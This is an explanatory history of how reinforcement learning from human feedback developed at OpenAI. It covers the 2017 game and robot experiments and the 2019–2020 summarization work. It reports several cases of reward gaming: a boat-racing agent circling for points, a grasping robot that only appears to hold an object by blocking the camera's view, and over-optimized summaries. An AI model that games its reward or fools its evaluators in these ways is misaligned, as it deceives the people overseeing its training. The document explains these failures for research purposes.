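# How reinforcement learning from human feedback passed from OpenAI's safety researchers to its post-training and product teams

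## How the method works and what owning it means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare the model's outputs, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the original model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced the method for deep learning in 2017, in experiments with video games and simulated robots. OpenAI's safety researchers then applied it to language models. By early 2022 it had reached the company's customers through InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and by the end of that year a different OpenAI team had used it to build ChatGPT.

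The safety researchers wanted machines to do what people intend when nobody can write the intention down as a formula. A company selling a language model wants something similar for its own reasons, and can use much the same procedure. This makes it hard to say whose method RLHF was at a given time, and people still argue about whether the safety work sped up commercial AI. The procedure also has several parts (the labels, the reward model and the training run), which different people can own.

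### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens so far, and it writes a passage by repeating this. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model only to predict the next token in a collection of web pages, books and code. The collection usually contains between 5 and 50 trillion tokens, sometimes more, according to Lambert (2026), *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture by a researcher who trains openly released models.

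Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Lambert gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as if filling in a list. After further training, the same model gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

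The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write or select good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The objective hardly changes, since the model is still predicting the next token, but the training text now consists of these prompts, each followed by its answer.

But training by imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It also pushes the model to imitate the poor examples in the collection along with the good ones, and it requires someone who can write the answer. Most people can tell which of two summaries is better much faster than they can write one themselves, and RLHF relies on these quicker judgments.

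Researchers now call everything after pretraining "post-training" (OpenAI also has a team of that name, which prepares models for release). Early post-training took far less computation than pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) Together, the two later stages used less than 2 percent as much computation as pretraining. A small team could therefore do RLHF, but only if another team had already trained a base model and was willing to share it.

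In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the RLHF model did about equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and the company concluded that exam ability came mostly from pretraining. Lambert similarly thinks that pretraining limits what a model can do, and that post-training in general helps the model reach that limit. He is less sure that this holds for the very large reinforcement-learning runs of recent years, which may be teaching new abilities.

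The term "post-training" also now covers more than RLHF. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a technique called direct preference optimization. For mathematics and code, many use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs the tests, without using human preferences. AI models also supply much of the feedback that people used to give. Lambert said in March 2026 that human preferences "haven't gone away" but were no longer the industry's main focus.

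### The procedure, step by step

RLHF for language models starts with a fine-tuned model and a set of prompts. The developers have the model write several outputs for each prompt and ask labelers, usually contractors, which they prefer. Labelers compare outputs instead of scoring them out of ten, which would carry more information, because people struggle to score consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful. Their labelers picked the best of four outputs. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine at a time, which is efficient because ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives thirty-six.

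Next comes the reward model. The developers typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, remove the last layer, which predicts tokens, and put in one that outputs a single number. They train this network so that differences between its scores match the labelers' choices. If *r(x, A)* is the score for output A on prompt *x*, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

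where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and the formula gives about 0.73: the reward model predicts that a labeler would choose A roughly 73 times in 100. In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labeler's actual choice. If the labeler did choose A, the penalty here is about 0.31. If the labeler chose B it is 1.31, and the training moves the two scores toward each other.

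This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 50 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning until someone sets a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by labelers averaged zero.

The language model itself is then trained further. It receives a prompt and writes a complete answer, and the episode ends when the reward model scores that answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the score to adjust the language model. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which slightly raises the probability of outputs that scored higher than expected, slightly lowers the probability of the others, and limits how far any one update is likely to go.

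Training against the reward model without limits goes wrong because the reward model is only an approximation built from a limited set of comparisons. A model trained against it for long enough will find outputs that score well but read badly. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of summarizing models against one reward model with varying strength and having labelers compare the results with summaries written by people. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the labelers' actual preferences fell further below what the reward model predicted, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

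The standard remedy is to charge the model for drifting away from where it started:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *y* is an output, π is the probability that a model gives to it, and β is a coefficient that the developers choose. Averaged over the new model's own outputs, the log ratio is the KL divergence between the two models, so papers call this term the KL penalty. If output A, which scored 1.2, has a log ratio of 3, the new model is about twenty times as likely to write it as the starting model was. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and A's reward drops to 0.9. An output that scores only 1.0, but that both models are equally likely to write, has no penalty and now gets a higher reward than A.

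According to Stiennon and colleagues, the term keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer. It also keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are still useful. Ouyang and colleagues added another term that rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text, because without it, the model did worse on standard language tests. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting comparisons on the improved model's outputs, fitting a new reward model and training further.

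### Five questions about ownership

Who "owned" RLHF at OpenAI at a given time depends on five questions, and the answers may not all be the same people.

1. Who chose the goal? The procedure alone will not tell you. Ouyang and colleagues concede in a footnote that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before deploying them. The difference they claim is one of purpose: a company does this to get a model that works well for its own use, whereas they meant to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems. Two teams could run identical code and be doing different jobs.

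2. Who employed the staff and ran the training? Since nearly everyone here worked for OpenAI, this mostly means which team they belonged to and who led it. It also covers the use of the base model and of the computers. The labelers are a case apart, as OpenAI hired them through outside firms such as Upwork and Scale AI.

3. Who instructed the labelers and held the data? This is probably the question that people most underrate. The reward model has no notion of quality apart from the labelers' choices, so whoever writes the instructions has a large hand in what the finished model will do. Ouyang and colleagues are frank about it: they wrote the instructions and answered the labelers' queries in a chat room, and so in part they were aligning the model to their own preferences and, by proxy, to OpenAI's. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, who thereby had some influence as well.

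4. Who decided on release? A team can set the goal, run the training and manage the labelers, and still have no say in whether the public gets the model or when.

5. Who received the credit? Credit matters to careers, and it also shapes what later readers believe about the other four questions.

Writing the instructions for labelers does not give full control over the result. Ziegler and colleagues sent Scale AI written instructions and about a hundred worked examples. On four-way choices, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, but with Scale's labelers only 38 percent of the time on one task and 46 percent on another. Random guessing would give 25 percent. The model learned from how the labelers applied the instructions. In 2023 OpenAI reported a related problem with GPT-4, tracing some unwanted behavior to underspecified instructions. Part of its remedy was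 to have GPT-4 grade outputs against human-written rubrics, so the people who wrote the rubrics also influenced the reward.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

Most of what outsiders know about who did what comes from four kinds of source: author lists, contribution notes, participants' recollections and press reports.

Author lists are the easiest evidence to find, but also the easiest to read too much into. The InstructGPT paper has twenty authors, all listed under "OpenAI". The list shows that they all had some part in the work, but a reader can't tell from it whether someone was a researcher or a product manager, or who could overrule whom. The order of the names is a poor guide too. Stiennon and colleagues put four of their authors in random order, so Nisan Stiennon comes first by chance, while Paul Christiano, who led the team, comes last.

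Research on authorship in other fields gives further reason for care. Patience, Galli and colleagues (2019), in *Intellectual contributions meriting authorship*, surveyed close to 6,000 highly cited scientists and found that views on what merits authorship varied widely even within one discipline. *And the credit goes to …*, a study of social scientists, reports that both ghost authorship (leaving out someone who contributed) and honorary authorship (listing someone who did not) are common. Neither study covers AI companies, but it would be a little surprising if companies with products to sell were much stricter about authorship.

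A contribution note is better evidence. First-page footnotes are the only evidence in the papers themselves that the summarization work belonged to OpenAI's "Reflection team" and InstructGPT to its "Alignment team" under Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike. The GPT-4 report gives much more detail, listing John Schulman as overall lead for reinforcement learning and alignment, Shengjia Zhao as reward model lead, Wojciech Zaremba as human data lead, and Leike and Lowe as alignment co-leads. A separate entry credits fourteen people with "Foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work". Leike and Lowe are among them, but Schulman and Christiano are not. Christiano had left OpenAI by the time the InstructGPT paper came out, and his absence shows that such a note covers one project's contributors rather than the history of the method.

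Job titles still leave authority vague, and the note doesn't show whether an alignment co-lead could have stopped a training run. Researchers seem to have modest faith in contribution statements. In *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, a survey of authors, 67.2 percent agreed that such statements do not prevent honorary authorship. Companies also choose how much to disclose. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training method and how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety, so from 2023 the published record has names and job titles but much less information about the work behind them.

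Participants' recollections can include what papers leave out, such as motives, unpublished arguments, and who made the final decisions. But participants have reputations to protect, and some own shares in the company or work for a rival. What someone said in 2018 about why they were working on RLHF is better evidence of their motive than what they said after ChatGPT had made the method famous. If several people who have since fallen out give the same account, it is probably right.

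Press reports matter most for release decisions, which companies rarely document in public. Reporters' sources are often unnamed and may have taken a side in the dispute they describe. Reporters may also well write "OpenAI researchers" without saying which ones, which is the question here. A report that gives dates or quotes an internal message deserves more weight than one that only describes a mood. For some decisions, though, outsiders have only an unnamed insider's account.

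## 2017: learning from human preferences in games and simulated robots

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn reward. Someone has to write the rule that determines the reward. This is easy for chess, because a few lines of code can recognize checkmate. But most tasks people want done are much harder to put into a formula, and a slightly wrong formula can produce absurd behavior. Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, described one case in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. An agent playing a boat-racing game scored points by hitting targets along the course. It ended up circling in a small lagoon full of targets and never finished the race.

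In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the reward formula with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of short video clips of the agent. The researchers did not claim to have invented RLHF, though people sometimes credit the paper with inventing it.

The equation for turning scores into predicted choices goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Lambert starts the history of RLHF with TAMER, a 2008 system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone that learns a reward from a person's scores of an agent's actions. Riad Akrour's group later had agents learn from preferences between whole runs. In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli proposed asking for preferences between short segments, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their method of asking closely follows this one. But Akrour's group worked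 on small problems, with rewards built from hand-coded features, and Wilson's group used simulated answers instead of real people's. Christiano and colleagues claimed that their new contribution was getting the idea to work with deep neural networks, on much harder tasks, at an affordable price. The 2019 review *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* likewise describes the work as extending existing preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning.

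### How the comparisons worked

The 2017 agents had no pretraining and began by acting at random. The system cut their behavior into clips of one to two seconds and showed a person two at a time. The person could choose either clip, rate them equal, or click "can't tell", in which case the system discarded the comparison.

The reward model gave a score to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum. The predicted probability that a person would prefer clip 1 was then

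$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = 0.9\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{clip 1}} r - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} r\Big) + 0.05$$

where *r* is the score of a moment and σ is the same logistic function as before. The 0.9 and the 0.05 come from an assumption that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. If clip 1 scores 1 point more than clip 2, the prediction is 0.71 instead of 0.73, which hardly matters. For very large differences it does matter, because the prediction can never go above 0.95. People hit the wrong key now and then even when one clip is obviously better. Without this allowance, one slip on an obvious pair would carry a huge penalty in training and could distort the reward model. With it, the penalty for a single comparison cannot exceed about 3.

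The researchers had to compromise on clip length. With single frames, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. People shown very short clips spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which the time needed to judge a clip grew in proportion to its length.

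Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid asking people about pairs whose answer was predictable, so they trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. The system drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, ran all three models on them, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models put the chance that a person prefers the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, either answer will show that at least one model is badly off. If all three predict 0.8, there is probably less to learn. The researchers call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

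### What the agents learned

The main experiments covered eight tasks in a physics simulator, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward or keeping a pendulum upright, and seven Atari video games. Each has a built-in score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used afterwards to grade the result. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also let episodes continue after a robot fell over, since an agent could learn from the ending alone that falling was bad.

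The researchers trained two sets of agents for comparison. One learned from the true reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The other learned from "synthetic" feedback, in which a program compared pairs of clips and always preferred the one with the higher true reward.

For the robots, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. On most tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. They were better on the "ant" robot task, where the instructions told people to put standing upright first. This was a more useful hint than the bonus for staying upright in the true reward.

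The Atari experiments used 5,500 human comparisons per game, and the results were more mixed. With synthetic feedback, agents came close to those trained on the true reward on Pong and BeamRider after 3,300 comparisons. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never caught up. Human feedback was usually about as good as synthetic feedback or slightly worse. The exception was Enduro, a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it gets very little reward to learn from. People gave the agent credit for getting closer to other cars, and the agent trained on their feedback beat the one trained on the true reward.

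People answered a typical comparison in three to five seconds, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Because the labels already cost about as much as the computing, the researchers saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further.

The experiments show that the method can work with human feedback, but not how reliably, even though they cover many tasks. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five. For two of the eight robot tasks, one of the authors gave the feedback because time was short.

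The researchers also wanted to teach behavior for which no score existed. In the best-known example, they taught the one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. They also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips by hand, which multiplied backward rotation by a factor that rose with height and a few other quantities. The robot trained with this formula flipped too, but OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes its flip as "a lot less elegant", a judgment based on watching the videos rather than on a measurement.

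With similar numbers of comparisons, they taught a "cheetah" robot to run on one leg and an Enduro car to stay level with the others instead of passing them. The researchers who built the system gave the feedback for all three behaviors themselves. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* by Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), lists backflips among the things a non-expert's feedback can teach. That may well be true, but this experiment did not test it.

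### Where it failed

The agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, a game about hopping between colored blocks. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Leike and colleagues wrote that the system failed to work at all in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout".

Another failure appeared in Pong when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. According to Leike and colleagues, an agent that keeps exploring after the feedback stops will reach situations that nobody has judged. The reward model has to estimate their value, and when its estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek those situations out. The remedy was to keep asking people for comparisons throughout training.

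OpenAI also described a case that does not appear in the paper. A robot learning to grasp objects moved its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

The grasping case is more worrying than the Pong one. In Pong, the reward model didn't match what people wanted, and more comparisons corrected it. With the robot hand, people misjudged what they saw, so more comparisons from the same camera would only have trained the reward model to reproduce their mistake. The white lines worked because someone noticed the trick and knew how to expose it. Nobody would have known about the problem if the task had been too hard for anyone to check.

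### Why the safety researchers wanted it

Paul Christiano had been thinking about this problem before he joined OpenAI full time in 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post defending the work, he writes that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people rate a model's actions by their likely consequences, then train the model to take highly rated actions. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, and possibly to fail completely, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do harm faster than anyone could correct it.

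One remedy that interested him was iterated amplification. It starts with a model that can answer fairly simple questions. A person splits a harder question into simpler ones, gives those to copies of the model, and combines the answers. Together, the person and the copies can answer questions that neither could answer alone, which is the amplification. The developers then train the model to answer those harder questions directly, and they use the improved model in the next round. The group can also act as a judge. Someone rating a long computer program, for example, could have copies of the model check each part and report back. The hope is that the judge gets better as the model does, although errors can carry over from one round to the next.

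Each of these judgments takes a person's time and many runs of the model, so the scheme is practical only if a model can learn from a modest number of them. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought even ordinary human evaluations were too expensive to train on. They had little interest in what would go wrong once models were trained this way. He worked on RLHF to remove that objection and give people a reason to work on the deeper problems.

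He had considered using only synthetic feedback, which would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of comparisons. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. This was probably good advice. Synthetic feedback, computed from the true reward, would not have shown that people can be confused by a two-second clip of Qbert, or that they give a driver credit for nearly overtaking.

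Christiano wrote this years later, but Amodei gave a compatible account in July 2017, when the work did not yet need defending. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him, he thought that researchers had put most of their effort into making machines predict and act, and too little into giving them complex goals. If that was still true when very capable systems arrived, people would have little practice at specifying goals correctly. Amodei also told Wiblin that many of his colleagues at OpenAI doubted whether anyone could do concrete safety work yet, and that the paper was partly meant to show them that it was possible. Some were persuaded, but others replied that this was just machine learning and that they did not see the connection to more advanced AI.

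The blogger pressed that objection further, asking Amodei why anyone should do this work for altruistic reasons when industry also wants systems that do what people want. Amodei replied that safety research has short-term benefits but larger long-term ones, so others will tend to underinvest in it. He expected the work to have practical uses. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) reported him as saying that the results so far were limited to very simple environments, and listed writing and tech support among the tasks where the method might eventually help. He also told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI down and that his work might even speed it up, though he thought probably only slightly.

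### Who owned the 2017 work

Safety researchers at both OpenAI and DeepMind set the project's goal. OpenAI described the project as representative of its safety team's work, and Leike and colleagues described it as part of DeepMind's collaboration with OpenAI on technical safety. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks.

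The title page of the version posted in June 2017 lists Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. It lists no employer for Tom Brown. The version that Christiano and colleagues presented at a conference later that year lists Brown at Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, but a footnote states that he did the work while at OpenAI. OpenAI and DeepMind therefore contributed three authors each.

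The researchers also controlled the feedback, and no customers supplied tasks or data. They wrote short instructions telling contractors to look at two clips and "select the one in which better things happen". For Atari, contractors first had to play the game for five minutes. If the clips ran out for more than a couple of minutes, contractors were to message "@tom" on Slack. This was presumably Brown, which suggests that OpenAI's side managed the day-to-day labeling.

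Release was simple because there was no product. The laboratories published the paper and announced it within a day of each other. That August, OpenAI also released the tools for free. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes a reward model that could plug into any agent, a sample agent, and a web page for collecting comparisons, in less than 1,000 lines of code apart from the agents. Anyone could then try the method, for safety research or any other purpose.

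Each laboratory credited the other's researchers in its announcement, and the paper's acknowledgments name four of the contractors. Amodei, a co-author, later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he listed the original human-preferences work among the things its founders had done.

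## 2018 to 2020: the safety team applies the method to language models

Christiano meant to move from games and simulated robots to language almost immediately. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls planning to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a first version of iterated amplification working around the end of that year. Both estimates were about two and a half times too optimistic.

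In mid-2017 Christiano built an early prototype on LSTMs with help from Alec Radford, later the lead author of the report on OpenAI's language model GPT-2. LSTMs are an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time and must store everything it has read in a fixed amount of memory. Transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, can access any earlier token directly. Christiano did not think the prototype was promising enough to scale up.

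Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges the winner. According to Christiano, he and Irving both thought language was the most important area to study, but Irving was more convinced of it.

The researchers thought that ordinary reward learning, like debate, needed language. Ziegler and colleagues argued that people express complicated goals in words, and that an agent may have to explain itself before a person can judge it accurately.

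In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and the team finished its first RLHF project in 2019. OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time, so the team had to build a lot of its own infrastructure for training and running large language models.

Several people both built language models and worked on RLHF, so the safety team was not simply borrowing models from a separate group. Three of the six people who wrote the GPT-2 report, Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Amodei, also co-wrote the 2019 RLHF paper. Five of that paper's eight authors later co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

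### The summarizers that copied

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, for four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction, happily in one and with physical description in the other. In the other two, it summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from Reddit, respectively.

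Labelers saw four outputs at a time, so they had to read each prompt only once. The reward model then had to predict a choice among four:

$$P(\text{labeler picks } y_b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{e^{r(x,y_0)}+e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}+e^{r(x,y_3)}}$$

With only two outputs, this is the same as the logistic formula. If one output scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.2, the predicted chance that a labeler picks the first is 0.73. With three other outputs that each score 0.2, the chance falls to about 0.48, nearly twice the 0.25 expected from random guessing.

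In the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations labelers preferred to those of the original model 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent of the time for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 comparisons did not improve the results. The researchers also trained a model using an automatic sentiment score from a classifier of Amazon reviews, and labelers preferred the model trained on human feedback to this one 77 percent of the time.

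The summarization model was trained on 60,000 comparisons and mostly learned to copy. In its summaries, 71 percent of the sentences for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles came whole from the source. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

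The model copied selectively. It opened its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words 28 percent of the time, but almost never when the post began with "hi" or "okay". Copying also kept its summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and judged 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. Only 8 and 19 were accurate for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names.

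One reason is that the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), adds that labelers wanted to work quickly and could do so by picking whichever summary copied from the source. The researchers themselves thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

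### Why nobody caught it in time

The team had outsourced quality control to Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected examples on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these examples into its freelancers' work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. This mostly tested whether a freelancer agreed with the trusted labelers. If those labelers had the wrong idea of a good summary, the test would favor freelancers who shared it. Scale did sometimes check against the researchers' own labels.

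The researchers collected labels "online", meaning that labelers judged the latest version of the model while it was training. Labels had to come back within about half an hour, which made them harder to check. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. The team often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended. A bug in any one part could also break the whole system.

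When the researchers later measured agreement on Reddit summaries, two labelers chose the same summary out of four 46 percent of the time, but a labeler and a researcher did so only 38 percent of the time. (The 38 percent figure comes from the paper's appendix, which has a more detailed breakdown; the main text gives 46 percent.) Labelers may have agreed more with each other than with the researchers because they shared a shortcut, but the samples were small enough that the difference could be chance.

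Another failure came from a code change that mistakenly reversed the sign of the reward, so a model meant to learn to write happy continuations was trained to write unhappy ones. This would normally produce gibberish, because reversing the reward also turns the penalty for drifting away from ordinary English into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the two reversals cancelled out and the model kept writing fluent text.

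The instructions told labelers never to choose sexually explicit continuations, however positive. A bug had reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that labelers, who could see the problem but had no power to stop it, could halt a bad run.

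### Getting labelers and researchers to agree

The next project, by Stiennon and colleagues, used the same basic method with larger models. The team also stopped sending its questions through Scale's automated service and instead hired about 80 contractors through Upwork and the labeling firms Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, which reduced the incentive to rush.

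The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then discussed disagreements with a few early labelers before writing instructions for the rest. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, starting with whether it captured the essence of the post. New labelers went through paid training, where they saw which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough.

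Labelers worked on a website the team had built. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. Between 10 and 20 percent of each person's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labelers. The researchers also answered questions from labelers in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and fired the weakest performers.

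The team also gave up online collection. It gathered comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far. Batching gave the researchers time to check the labels and let them work on one part of the system at a time.

After these changes, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2019 ones because they are for choices between two summaries, where guessing gives 50 percent agreement. But in 2019 labelers agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other, and by 2020 that gap had disappeared.

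Like the 2019 labelers, the new ones preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary. The team examined 143 of these judgments to check for mistakes. In 20 of them, the labeler had strongly preferred the copied sentences. Of the human-written summaries in those 20 cases, 13 left out a key point, often because the writer assumed the reader had seen the headline, and ten added facts not in the article. The researchers concluded that the new labelers had judged these cases reasonably.

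### Summaries that people preferred

Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts, partly because copying from the source text works badly there, whereas it had worked very well on news. They filtered the posts down to 123,169, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by its author. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. Labelers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries.

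The two main RLHF models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, and the larger model's about 70 percent of the time. Summaries from a model ten times the size of the smaller one, trained only to imitate human summaries, were preferred 43 percent of the time.

Part of this result was due to length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. OpenAI's project announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that correcting for length lowers the 70 percent figure to 65 percent. The larger model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although its summarization training had not included any.

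Labelers gave the larger model's summaries a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time, against 23 percent for the human-written ones. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the human summaries were the ones Reddit users had written under their own posts. OpenAI acknowledged that people could write better summaries and that its models had probably not reached human level.

A more serious gap is that the researchers never spent the same labeling budget on having people write excellent summaries for a model to imitate, which they said would have cost too much. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF beats imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but not how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from thousands of hours of careful work by labelers.

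### How far to trust the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues found that training too hard against the reward model eventually makes summaries worse. A formula in Ziegler and colleagues' paper helps explain why. For a given penalty coefficient β, the model that earns the highest penalized reward is

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

When the scores of two summaries differ by 0.2, the reward model predicts that labelers would choose the higher-scoring one only 55 percent of the time. If the starting model is equally likely to write either summary, the optimal model with β at 0.1 writes the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other. At 0.05 the ratio is about 55, and at 0.01 it is nearly 500 million. As β shrinks, small differences in score have a larger effect on what the model writes, even when those differences are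 just errors in the reward model. In practice training stops short of this optimum, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

The models moved away from their starting point quickly. With one version of the reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19. The final models used a β of 0.05, and the divergence ended at 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. To see how bad the results could get, the researchers pushed another model's divergence to 250. If its summaries were about 48 tokens long, that model was on average about 180 times as likely as the starting model to write each token in them. For the larger final model, the equivalent figure is about 1.3.

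According to OpenAI, labelers most liked summaries whose predicted reward was about equal to that of the top 1 percent of human-written ones. The announcement includes a summary with a predicted reward well above that level, which a person would reject at a glance. It is about a 28-year-old man who wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics, and it begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends in swearing.

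In one test, the researchers took good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" at the end. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, presumably because so many of its training posts did ask for advice. The larger one made this mistake only about a quarter of the time.

Over-optimization also affects automatic measures. The team tried selecting summaries by ROUGE, a standard score that counts words shared with a human-written summary. Quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences about 57 percent of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but no more often than chance on summaries from the RLHF models.

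### What "production-ready" meant

Christiano writes that the 2020 paper polished the earlier result "to the point where it seemed to be production-ready". He doesn't list his reasons, but the paper suggests several. The labels now reflected what the researchers wanted, and another team could follow the batch procedure. A small RLHF model also beat a much larger model trained by imitation, which matters to a company that pays for computing every time a customer uses its model. OpenAI similarly called the procedure more cost-effective for specific tasks than simply scaling up.

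Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the method could apply beyond summaries to any task where people can compare outputs, including dialogue and question answering.

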